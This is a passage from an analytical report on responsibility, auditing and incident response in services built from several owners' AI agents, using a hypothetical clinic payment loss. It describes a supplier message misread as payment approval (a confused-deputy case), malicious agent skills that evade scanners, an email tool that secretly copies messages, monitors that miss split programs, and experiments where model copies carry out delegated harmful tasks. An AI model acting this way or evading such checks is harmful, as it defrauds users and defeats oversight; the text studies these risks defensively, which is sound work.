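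*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its address, its model or software version, its authority to spend money, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behaviour. Such a record would have shown C's tool that A's orchestrator could pass on messages about payments but not approve payments. It would also have given the clinic an operator's name, provided somebody had checked the name before the registry accepted it.

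## Does checking the parts show that the whole is safe?

Every component in the clinic's service met its specification, so an auditor could have certified them all the day before the payment, and the clinic would still have lost €90,000.

If certificates for the parts reliably predicted how the whole behaves, each contributor could fairly answer only for its own certificate. If they don't, somebody has to answer for the combination. That is a reason to hold the assembler responsible or, if there is no assembler, the people who govern the platform.

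### What each owner takes for granted

Engineers who build systems from separate parts use a method called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each part's owner states what they assume about its inputs and what they guarantee about its outputs if those assumptions hold. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this lets engineers prove things about the whole system from proofs about its parts, without exploring every state the parts could reach together.

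Each component in a chain has an assumption, *a*, and a guarantee, *g*, numbered by the component's position. A chain of three components is safe if the user's input satisfies *a*₁, *g*₁ implies *a*₂, *g*₂ implies *a*₃, and *g*₃ implies the result the user needs. If any of these conditions fails, the argument no longer shows that the chain is safe.

| Component | What its owner assumes | What its owner guarantees | Does the assumption hold? |
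|---|---|---|---|
| B's model | The message is readable | The summary matches the message | Yes |
| A's orchestrator | The summary is faithful | It forwards the summary and invoice unchanged | Yes |
| D's registry | Owners register their own agents | Each listed agent is the one it claims to be | Yes |
| C's tool | An approval from a registered agent comes from a human at the customer | It pays only approved invoices | No, the supplier wrote it |

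B promised only a faithful summary, so it can keep that promise and still pass on a false claim. The table shows, before any money moves, that C assumes more than A guarantees. To fix this, either C must assume less or A must guarantee more.

The method doesn't determine which of them should make the change, but it makes their excuses easier to judge. A has a weak excuse if C published its assumption in a form that A's orchestrator could have checked automatically. More of the blame belongs to C if it kept the assumption secret.

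What the checks show depends largely on how precise the statements are. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) proposes contracts that list the inputs an agent needs and the outputs it must deliver. If C's contract listed only "approval" as an input, the supplier's sentence would satisfy it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the example of two firms' agents exchanging a record for a coffee purchase, with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

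Language models also meet their guarantees only most of the time. If three components each fail to meet their guarantee in at most 1% of tasks, something goes wrong in at most 3% of tasks, even if the failures tend to happen together. With 20 components, the limit is 20%. A service that has three such components and makes 1,000 payments a month could therefore make 30 wrong ones.

Checking software part by part already works on ordinary code. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) used contracts between functions to find confirmed bugs in heavily tested programs. Progress with agents is slower. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against a contract, but leaves combining contracts across agents to future work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no general way to verify arbitrary systems of agents from their parts.

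### Why a list of approved agents can't be enough

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that safe agents can form an unsafe pair. Suppose sender 1 only sends the number 1, and sender 2 only sends the number 2. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if another agent sends it a 1, and receiver 2 does so if another agent sends it a 2. Each of the four is harmless alone, but pairing a sender with the receiver that responds to its number makes the dangerous program run.

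In this example, an auditor can't write a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on the list. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both would have to be on it. So would sender 2 and receiver 1, for the same reason. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 would both be approved, and together they run the dangerous program.

An auditor could be stricter and reject both receivers, because each would do harm if it received a certain message. That would be safe but would exclude a lot of useful software. C's tool sends €90,000 to a stranger when it receives the right message, and people want a payment tool to be able to do that.

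Franco and Gershenson also show that monitoring each owner's agents separately can miss a dangerous program. The program can consist of two harmless pieces, each run by a different owner's agent. Each owner's monitor checks only one piece and lets it pass, even if it would have flagged the whole program. These proofs concern worst cases, so they don't show how often ordinary services fail.

### 200,000 services from 270 components

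Testing every combination avoids the problem in principle. Suppose D's registry lists 20 orchestrators, 50 models and 200 tools. An auditor could check these 270 components one by one, but they form 20 × 50 × 200 = 200,000 three-part services. At an hour each, one machine would need almost 23 years to test them all. If a service could use two tools, there would be nearly 20 million combinations.

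Those figures are for components that never change. An update to one tool affects 1,000 services, an update to one model affects 4,000, and an update to one orchestrator affects 10,000. If every component changed once a month and the auditor retested every affected service after each change, the auditor would run 600,000 tests a month.

An assembler can avoid most of this work by limiting the choice of parts. If A allowed only its own orchestrator, two models and five payment tools, it would have ten services to test. The clinic would lose little, because it probably doesn't care which of 200 tools pays its suppliers.

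### What a bill of materials certifies

Software firms already have good ways to check where components come from. A *software bill of materials* lists a product's components and their versions, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw one up. A digital signature lets A confirm that the model it downloaded is the file B published. *Build provenance* is a signed record of the source files and process used to produce a piece of software. For B's model, a similar record could name the base model and the training data.

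These tools show where a component came from and whether it has been altered, which makes them useful against malicious packages, but they do not show how components behave together. Two medicines can each be accurately labelled and properly sealed and still be dangerous to take together. All four of the clinic's components could have had complete and accurate records. A bill of materials that A drew up before release would not have included C's tool.

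### Experiments with agents that work together

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour when working alone predicts its behaviour in a pair. The researchers gave six models 49 harmful tasks, such as attacks on networks or private data. Each model first received the tasks directly. Then one copy of the model received each task and could delegate it to a second copy, which saw only the first copy's instructions.

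| Model | Fully complied alone | Second copy fully carried out its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 77.6% |

An assembler who chose the model that scored best when tested alone would have picked Qwen, which had the second-worst score when tested in a pair. Delegation made Claude and Kimi safer, so testing the parts can either overstate or understate the safety of the whole.

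The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first copy in the delegated runs was also under pressure, such as a deadline, which may explain some of the increase. The second column may also include instructions that the first copy had already made harmless. This matters most for GPT-5 and Gemini, which passed on the harmful intent in only 2% of tasks. The result for DeepSeek is more convincing because it did so in 65.3% of tasks. None of the models was fully safe alone.

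A safeguard that works in one combination of parts may not work in another. One safeguard, accountability tracing, cut DeepSeek's harmful delegation from 65.3% to 6.1%, but with GPT-5 the share of fully executed tasks rose from 36.7% to 53.1%.

Other experiments also support this. Franco and Gershenson cite work by Jones and colleagues in which a combination of models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for single models. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), attacks led to harmful answers in 553 of 900 trials when an orchestrator used weaker helpers, but in only 11 of 540 when the helpers were as strong as the orchestrator. The second result partly supports component testing, since testing the helpers would at least have identified the weak ones.

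Evidence also comes from a real market, though not one involving language models. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36%, even though the algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. An auditor who examined one station's algorithm would have found a program that set prices to earn a profit, as it should.

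Checking the parts is still worthwhile. Reid and colleagues report that poor coordination between agents caused about a third of the failures in one study of multi-agent systems. The rest had other causes, some of which ordinary component tests could find.

### The Balancer theft

On 3 November 2025, thieves took more than $100 million in cryptocurrency from Balancer, a set of blockchain programs for trading tokens. Several security firms had audited the code.

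The programs rounded some amounts in the trader's favour. This hardly mattered when a pool's balances were large, but rounding 9.9 down to 9 loses 9%. A separate feature let traders carry out a long series of swaps and settle only at the end. The attacker used it to push the pool's balances down to tiny amounts, then repeated swaps until the rounding errors had distorted the price of the pool's own shares.

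The theft is only partly an example of interaction harm, because the rounding was a defect and a single project had built both features. But the auditors missed what the two features could do together, even though they could read all the code and the programs always gave the same output for the same input. An auditor of the clinic's service would lack both advantages.

### The Australian report on agents from several organizations

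In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organization, argue that a system made of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. They also argue that who can test the system depends on how much governance the agents' owners share.

| Setting | Who can set controls | How to test the whole |
|---|---|---|
| One organization governs every agent | That organization | Run all the agents together in an isolated copy of the service |
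| Several organizations accept common rules | Each for its own agents, and the shared framework for what passes between them | Require joint tests in a shared environment |
| Open environment without common rules | Each only for its own agents, unless owners adopt voluntary standards | Attack one's own agent as a hostile stranger might |

The clinic's service belongs in the third row because A and C had no agreement. In such cases, Reid and colleagues advise firms to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. A firm can then restrict what its own agent may do or rely on voluntary standards and shared infrastructure, which are still immature. D could move its members into the second row by requiring joint tests for listing.

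The report also describes the failure that cost the clinic its money, known as the *confused deputy*. This happens when a program uses its power to carry out a request from somebody who lacks that power. In the clinic's case, C's tool had the power to pay the supplier, which the supplier itself lacked. The report recommends checking authority again at every important action, because "upstream output should not be treated as proof of authorisation".

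Another control is a *structured handoff*, in which agents exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. If the form had included a field for the clinic's signature and that field had been empty, C's tool could have stopped and prompted for the signature. The owners would also need to agree on what each field means, or a supplier's signature might end up in the clinic's field.

Reid and colleagues offer these controls as options and did not test them. They also found, in talks with a selection of firms, that few organizations deliberately connect several agents yet. There is therefore little experience from real services to show which controls work.

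### Who commissions an audit of the whole

Somebody has to order an audit of the combination, pay for it and act on the result. For a service with a fixed list of components, that should be A. A may also have a legal reason to do this. Gabison and Xian expect that when an AI agent selects other agents, American courts will be more likely to ask whether its principal supervised it carelessly than whether the principal chose carelessly. A record of regular tests would be much better evidence of careful supervision than a certificate from the day A chose a component.

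In an open registry, A can't audit combinations it has never heard of. D could use listing fees to audit the most popular ones and warn users about the rest. If nobody commissions an audit, the clinic is in effect testing the service at its own expense.

The auditor would need A's instructions to the orchestrator, a copy of B's model, D's listing rules and a test version of C's tool that follows the real rules without moving money. C may refuse to provide this test version. A could build an imitation, but Reid and colleagues warn that a test with an imitation depends on the builder's assumptions about the other firm's agent. If A's engineers had believed that payment tools always require a signature, their imitation would have required one and the service would have passed.

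### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a small set of actions in an isolated environment, then adding more as confidence grows. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for whole markets of agents. The markets would be cut off from the open internet and the financial system, and people would check outputs before those outputs had any effect outside.

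Auditors should also introduce faults on purpose, such as a corrupted message, a missing agent or two tools that contradict each other. They can then see whether the service contains the fault or makes it worse. *HARP* (2026) offers a measure of this, the harm across the whole system divided by the harm at the point of attack. If a false approval scores 2 where it enters and the whole run scores 10, the service has amplified the harm fivefold.

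The rarer the failure the auditor wants to rule out, the more runs are needed. If 300 independent runs produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, which is feasible for A's ten services but not for 200,000. Clean runs also provide no evidence about situations the auditor never tried. The clinic's problem, for example, would not have appeared in a million runs with honest suppliers, though a single run with a dishonest one would probably have revealed it.

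### Monitoring after release

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a method for catching bad collective behaviour while a system is running. The method records what the agents do, looks for a lasting change in their behaviour, estimates which agents are responsible, and adjusts those agents' rewards or policies.

The method detects change by keeping a running score. Suppose the clinic's service normally handles two second-hand approvals a day, and A tolerates one more. Each day the score rises by the number of approvals above three, or falls by the number below three, but never goes below zero. With 2, 6, 5 and 7 approvals over four days, the score would be 0, 3, 5 and 9. If A set the alarm at 8, it would go off on the fourth day. This is a sensible way to notice gradual drift, but it would not have stopped the clinic's single wrong payment.

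The 2025 conference abstract reports that the method prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90% of the configurations tested and significantly reduced inequality. A later version, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025), reports more modest results. Across 87,480 simulated runs of nine methods and variants, the full method led to fewer rule violations than ordinary learning agents in 96% of the settings, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. With 50 agents sharing a limited resource, the violation rate fell from 75.4% to 62.6%. With 500 agents and no saboteurs, the reduction was 1.5%. The effect on inequality was mixed.

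A fixed limit that blocked greedy requests reduced violations to zero. If the owners already know which action is harmful, such as paying on a supplier's word, a simple rule is likely to work better than a learning system.

The simulated agents played two simple games about sharing resources, which are very different from reading invoices. The test also used an ordinary event log instead of the tamper-proof ledger that the method requires. Almost all the improvement came from changing the agents' policies directly, and alarms alone or changes to rewards alone achieved almost nothing. This is the biggest difficulty for a composed service, because A could change its own orchestrator's policy but cannot change C's tool.

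A simpler way to monitor is to compare the result with what the user asked for. A could check every payment against the clinic's purchase orders. Where staff do the checking, Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see how many the staff catch. If a clerk misses half of the planted false approvals, A learns that this safeguard is unreliable.

### When a component changes

An audit covers only the versions the auditor tested. A bill of materials lets A see when the service no longer matches the one that passed. A decides when to replace its copy of B's model, but it would need a contractual right to advance notice of changes to C's tool. A could also send the same set of false approvals to C's test version every morning and check whether the response has changed.

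A change does not always require a completely new audit. If C's tool is one of the five on A's list, only two of the ten services use it. A can suspend those two until they pass the tests again and keep the other eight running.

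## Who can stop the harm and repair the service?

When the clinic discovers that €90,000 has gone, A's orchestrator is still running and may already be reading the next supplier's message. Somebody needs to stop the service within minutes, long before a court decides who should pay, which could take two years.

The five views put the burden on owners with very different powers. If the liable owner can't stop the harm or repair the service, the victim gets compensation at best. That owner might be able to buy the missing power. For example, A could pay C for the right to have C's tool suspended on request. But A would have to arrange this before the incident, and could do so only with suppliers it knows.

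### The six stages of an incident

Firms that run software usually handle an incident in six stages. They detect it, notify the people affected, contain the damage, repair the cause, restore the service and report to the authorities.

| Stage | Who has the power | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The clinic sees its bank account, C sees its tool's payments, and D could compare complaints about many tools | A and C, as far as contracts or ordinary care require; nobody for the service as a whole |
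| Notify | A can warn the clinic and find C through its trace; D can post a warning in the registry | A towards the clinic; C towards its own customers |
| Contain | A can switch off the orchestrator, C can block payments, and D can strike out an agent | A and C once they know of the danger; D only if a court finds that it owes a duty of care |
| Repair | C can demand a signature, or A can label outsiders' claims | A under its contract; C if its rule counts as a security flaw in a product it sells |
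| Restore | A and C each control their own restart | A under its contract |
| Report | A and C, who have most of the facts | Possibly nobody |

D can reach every user of the registry but has the weakest duties of the three. C may supply forty other assemblers, and only C can warn them all, but A may be the one that discovers the fault. If A fixes its own orchestrator and tells nobody, the other forty services stay exposed.

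A and C also need to coordinate to restore the service. If A switches the orchestrator back on before C has changed its rule, the next false approval will go through. A should therefore repeat its tests with false approvals before restarting the orchestrator.

### Thirty-five minutes in July 2024

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people in a cryptocurrency, TAO, for supplying AI models and computing power or for judging what others supply. On 2 July 2024 a thief began to empty its users' wallets. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) summarizes a post-mortem in which the Opentensor Foundation, which develops the network, gave its timeline of the theft. Manifold, a firm that builds on the network, published its own account, *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024).

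| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19:06 | The thief starts to transfer users' tokens |
| 19:20 | The thief starts to move tokens to Ethereum over a *bridge*, a service that carries value between blockchains |
| 19:26 | The foundation notices an unusual volume of transfers |
| 19:27 | Outsiders warn Manifold |
| 19:31 | Manifold and the bridge's team close the bridge |
| 19:41 | The foundation puts the blockchain in "safe mode", which halts all transactions |
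| 20:08 | Manifold's staff join the foundation's emergency group |

The thief took about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million, and moved 3,000 TAO across the bridge before it closed. The thief could not tell that the bridge had stopped working and sent another 10,000 TAO into it. Two teams with no control over the blockchain therefore trapped nearly a third of the stolen money, ten minutes before the foundation acted.

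The theft had begun six weeks earlier. On 22 May somebody used leaked credentials to upload a fake version 6.12.2 of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the public index Python programmers install packages from. The foundation tried to upload the real version 6.12.2 later that day. Manifold thinks the upload script reported an error that staff may have missed during a long network upgrade. The fake version sent users' private keys to a website whose address closely resembled the foundation's. The thief collected keys and waited until July to use them.

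The foundation said the attack had not affected the blockchain itself. This is true in the same sense that the clinic's components all worked, because the blockchain carried out transfers signed with genuine keys.

The foundation was also able to halt the network, which had been described as decentralized, on its own and without a vote, within 15 minutes of noticing trouble. It put the network's validators, the computers that process transactions, behind a firewall so that no other computer could connect to them. Users benefited from the halt, but it affected everybody, including people who had never installed the fake package. About 35 hours after the last transaction, The Block reported that the network was still closed. Any service that needed to pay for a model in TAO would have had to wait.

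### The compromised wallet of March 2026

Attackers tried much the same thing again with bittensor-wallet, the official package for managing keys. In *bittensor-wallet 4.0.2 Compromised on PyPI*, Likhith (2026) reports that the malicious version appeared at about 05:06 UTC on 15 March 2026 and that the maintainers withdrew it at about 12:06 on 17 March. Likhith gives the exposure as roughly 48 hours, but those times are about 55 hours apart.

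Whenever a user unlocked a wallet, the malware sent the key to the attacker. It had three separate ways to do this, so blocking one was not enough. A scanner run by Socket, a security company, flagged the malware. The maintainers at Opentensor then withdrew the release, which Socket could not do itself.

Even the maintainers could not take back what the attacker had already received. Anyone who had unlocked a wallet with version 4.0.2 had to create new keys and move their money before the attacker took it, and nobody else could do this for them. Containing the harm therefore depended on warning each user individually, which is difficult on a network where many people use pseudonyms.

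### Covenant AI and the three keys

In April 2026 a dispute broke out over who holds power in Bittensor, a network of *subnets* that are each a separate market for one kind of AI work. The network pays each subnet newly created tokens called emissions. Covenant AI, which ran three subnets and had trained a large language model on many contributors' computers, announced on 9 April that it was leaving. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets, stopped the team from moderating its own channels, discontinued its infrastructure and sold tokens to pressure it. The price of TAO, Bittensor's token, fell 15% within two hours.

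The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves denied this the next day. He said he could not suspend emissions. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism. He said he did not know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the charge that he controlled the three keys needed to upgrade the network.

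That last charge matters most for a victim who wants the network stopped or changed. Unchained reported that Tao Papers, a site that published material from whistleblowers, alleged that 38 of 41 upgrades had come from infrastructure Steeves controlled, with the other two keyholders signing within minutes. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three colleagues approving an urgent fix they had already discussed would also sign quickly.

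According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control upgrades and other privileged operations, and token holders have no vote on the blockchain. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* explains that only approved operators can produce blocks of transactions. A court that looked only at who holds TAO, Bittensor's token, would therefore miss the people able to act, whether or not it decided that control makes someone a partner.

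Steeves's defence also shows that someone can have power over a contributor without holding a key. He said that his sales had changed Covenant's emissions in the same way as any other holder's sales would. But someone with a very large holding can reduce a contributor's income much further than an ordinary holder can, without breaking any rule.

Bittensor plans to give up some of this central control. Under its *Governance Plan*, two of the three members of a "Triumvirate" would have to approve a proposal, and up to 32 representatives would then review it. Bittensor had not deployed this plan by August 2026. Steeves expected a new system before the end of the year, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. Bittensor also plans to let token holders' stakes determine who produces blocks.

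The new arrangement might cope badly with an emergency like the one in July 2024. An approved proposal would wait at least 24 hours unless 75% of the reviewers supported it, so acting within minutes would require 24 of the 32 reviewers to vote that quickly. The foundation would no longer run the computers it put behind a firewall. Operators with a third of the voting weight could still prevent transactions from becoming final by switching off their machines, but someone would have to contact them first. Dare's complaint and the victims' needs therefore conflict, because removing the founders' control over the network also removes their ability to stop it.

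### Reversing a theft, and stealing by vote

The best-known reversal of a blockchain theft took place in 2016. The DAO, an investment fund run by blockchain programs, had raised about $150 million in ether. On 17 June an attacker took 3.6 million ether by using a flaw that allowed repeated withdrawals before the program updated the balance. Under the fund's rules, that ether had to stay in a separate account for about four weeks before anyone could spend it.

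During the delay, Ethereum's developers first proposed freezing the stolen ether, but researchers found that this change would let attackers clog the network. The developers then wrote a version of Ethereum's software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the people running the network adopted it on 20 July. A minority refused because they thought that if a blockchain's history could be changed for one set of victims, it could be changed for anyone with enough influence. They kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

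The clinic can't expect such help. The DAO held roughly 14% of all ether, so nearly everyone on the network had an interest in the outcome, but no one would split Ethereum over €90,000. C could still copy the waiting period. If its tool held any first payment above €5,000 for a day, the clinic would have time to object, and nobody would need the power to reverse the payment.

Beanstalk, a blockchain project that issued a dollar-linked cryptocurrency, lost about $182 million in April 2022 when an attacker abused an emergency power in its voting rules. The power let holders of two thirds of the votes immediately carry out any proposal that was at least a day old. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's assets and waited a day. Then, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to obtain the votes, approved the proposal, took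 the assets and repaid the loan.

In one case, a proposal had been public for a day, but nobody who could cancel it understood what it would do. The emergency rule was designed for quick repairs but allowed any change, including a payment to the person who proposed it. ENS, the DAO behind a naming system for Ethereum, published a proposal for a much narrower power. A small group would be able to cancel a transaction that was waiting to take effect and do nothing else, and anyone could revoke that power after two years.

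### One volunteer and the xz backdoor

Some components have owners who are willing to repair them but don't have the time. Lasse Collin maintained xz, a free compression tool found in most versions of the Linux operating system, as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 several accounts complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and urged him to let someone else help. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. A contributor called Jia Tan had been sending useful work for months, and Collin gradually gave him the power to publish releases.

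In early 2024 Jia Tan published two versions of xz with a hidden backdoor, which would have let its maker run commands on many of the computers that used them. The complaining accounts were probably part of the plan. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He investigated and announced the backdoor on 29 March. Neither Freund nor Microsoft was responsible for xz.

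Linux distributors went back to older versions within a day or so. GitHub, which hosted the code, closed the project's page and suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's. This was understandable, since GitHub did not yet know whom to trust, but it shut out the one person who knew the code well and made the evidence harder for others to study. Collin released a clean version two months later.

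A law that made Collin liable would not have given him more time, and might have led him to abandon xz sooner. But finding help for overworked maintainers also carries a risk, since the person who finally helped Collin was the attacker.

### How slowly a fix travels

After a component's owner fixes it, the fix still has to reach everyone who depends on the component. Log4j is a free Java library that programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting it to log a particular piece of text. They published a fix almost at once, but it was incomplete, so they released three more versions that month.

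Google's James Wetter and Nicky Ringland examined Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, about a week after the disclosure. More than 35,000 packages, over 8% of the total, depended on the affected code. Only about 7,000 used it directly. The rest relied on it through other packages, and most of the affected packages were five or more levels removed from it. Nearly 5,000 of the affected packages, or about one in seven, had been repaired by then.

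Each level may have a different owner. If five owners in a chain each take a week to test and publish an update, the fix takes five weeks to pass through the chain, even though no owner was especially slow. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

Automatic updates would speed up repairs, but they spread attacks just as quickly. In June 2026, attackers put malicious code into releases of Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. Many projects were set to accept version 1.11.21 or any compatible later one, so their computers installed the malicious version 1.11.22 without anyone choosing it (Microsoft, 2026).

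A sensible compromise is to wait a few days before installing ordinary updates and to install urgent security fixes at once. A three-day wait would have protected users from the March 2026 Bittensor wallet, which the maintainers withdrew after 55 hours. It probably would not have helped against the 2024 fake package, which nobody caught for weeks.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

AI agents can acquire new parts in the same way. ClawHub is a marketplace of *skills* for OpenClaw agents. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent uses to perform a task. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish one. In early 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%, according to *ASTELD* (2026). By 5 February the count of malicious skills had reached at least 1,184.

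*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) traces the malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to paid AI services. Because ClawHub did not check who its publishers were, it could not have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

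ClawHub responded by having every skill scanned. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and found five harmful skills that the scanners had let through. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, apparently because scanners tend to skip very large files. Another fetched its list of financial products from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could change what the agent recommended after the scan. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

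The marketplace's operator was able to contain the attack and did so, which supports the view that a platform should answer for what it lists. But outside researchers found both the original campaign and the five skills that got past the screening. A platform liable for harmful listings would have a reason to pay for finding them itself.

### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a component from a registry only stops new downloads from that registry. In 2025 a developer added one line of code to postmark-mcp, a tool AI agents use to send email, so that it secretly copied every message to him. When Koi Security asked him about it, he deleted the package, but every installed copy kept forwarding email. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, though this probably overstates the number of users, since one firm may download it many times.

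Some copies go by other names. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) studies skills that borrow from each other without declaring it, and proposes mapping these copies so that people who discover a harmful one can find others that may need checking. A skill may also install something that outlasts it. Unit 42 describes early ClawHub skills that scheduled a regular task on the user's computer. The task kept contacting the attacker after the user removed the skill.

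B can't recall the downloaded copies of its model either. *Revocation* works better when a component needs somebody's permission each time it acts. C's tool runs on C's servers, so C can switch it off for everyone at once. D can remove A's orchestrator from the registry, and a tool that checks the registry before every payment will refuse the orchestrator immediately. If the tool saves the registry's data and refreshes it once a day, the orchestrator could keep making payments for up to 24 hours.

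D could instead issue credentials that expire after an hour unless D renews them. A revoked agent would then stop within an hour, even if nobody notified the tools. But a two-hour failure of D's own system would also stop every honest agent.

### When revocation does the harm

In March 2016 a programmer removed his packages from npm, the main store of JavaScript code, after a dispute over a name. One of them, left-pad, had 11 lines and added spaces to the beginning of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, many without their developers knowing, and their builds began to fail. npm put the package back about two hours later, against its author's wishes.

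Revoking a payment tool can do more harm than a failed build, which is an inconvenience. If D revoked C's tool on a Friday evening because of one wrong payment, hundreds of clinics might be unable to pay for supplies they needed that weekend. C could limit the damage by blocking only payments that depend on a second-hand approval, and A could pass the others to the clinic's staff. The clinic should in any case be able to order dressings by telephone.

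A stolen key or a tool built to steal justifies immediate revocation, no matter what breaks. If a component is merely defective, giving a few hours' notice before revoking it may cause less harm overall. The power to revoke can also be abused. A rival could file false complaints about C's tool, or D's largest token holder could punish a critic, and Dare accused Steeves of something similar. Whoever revokes a component should therefore have to publish a reason, and its owner should be able to get a quick review.

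### Who has to report an incident

Three laws with current or approaching deadlines cover parts of this field.

| Law | Whom it binds | What they must report | Deadline | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | 11 September 2026; open-source stewards from 11 December 2027 |
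| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health or property | Usually 15 days, less in the gravest cases | In practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |

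Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the reporting period begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the manufacturer must submit its final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and its final report on an incident within a month of the 72-hour notice. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

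The start date for Article 73 is not obvious. The 2026 amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, but Article 73 is in another chapter. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so it is hard to see who could have to report an incident before those rules apply. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* also lists incident reporting among the delayed duties. The table therefore gives the European Union's two dates for the high-risk rules.

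SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold few companies reach. It covers incidents including catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model that injures somebody, and theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury.

These laws probably wouldn't require anyone to report the clinic's loss. Ordering medical supplies is not a high-risk use, and B's small model is far below California's threshold. The Cyber Resilience Act might apply if the supplier lied to get the money, because C's rule would then look like an exploited vulnerability. If the supplier made an honest mistake, there would be no malicious actor and perhaps no security incident, although the clinic would have lost the same €90,000. A and C could also argue that they offer online services, not products under the Act.

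All three laws place the reporting duty on the maker of a particular product, system or model, and none requires anyone to report on a combination. If A and C both had to report, A would describe its orchestrator and C its tool, possibly to authorities in different countries. ENISA normally receives a copy of each report and could match the two if both included the same task number.

If the clinic had connected free components itself, there might be no manufacturer to make a report. The AI Act can treat an organization as the provider of a system it builds for its own use, but Article 73 would apply only if the system were high-risk. A DAO without a legal form may be the only party that has seen the same failure in several services, but keeping a registry does not by itself give it a duty under any of the three laws. The Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone report vulnerabilities, incidents and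 near misses voluntarily, but ENISA's reporting platform does not yet accept voluntary reports.

### Arrangements the owners could make beforehand

The owners could close many of these gaps without a new law by putting somebody in charge. As with audits, that should be A if the list of components is fixed. In an open registry, D could pay a security firm to act as coordinator and make cooperation with it a condition of listing. The coordinator would warn the other owners, keep one record of what each owner had done, decide when it was safe to restart the service, and send any reports the law required.

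The coordinator also needs the power to suspend listings. D could give emergency keys to three organizations, any two of which could suspend a listing for 72 hours. They could not move money or change code, and they would need a vote to suspend the same listing again. They would also have to publish their reasons within a day. This power would expire after two years unless the token holders renewed it. Thieves who stole two of the keys could suspend listings for three days, but they could not drain funds the way Beanstalk's attacker did.

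None of this works if the coordinator can't reach anybody. Manifold said it closed the bridge mostly because it was in the "right place & right time", since outsiders happened to know whom to call. Many websites already publish a file called security.txt, which gives an address for reporting security problems and must include an expiry date. D could require the same of every listed agent, send a test message twice a year and suspend owners who don't answer. A pseudonymous owner could comply without giving a name. This would be a big change for registries like those built on ERC-8004, where nobody can contact most of the agents.

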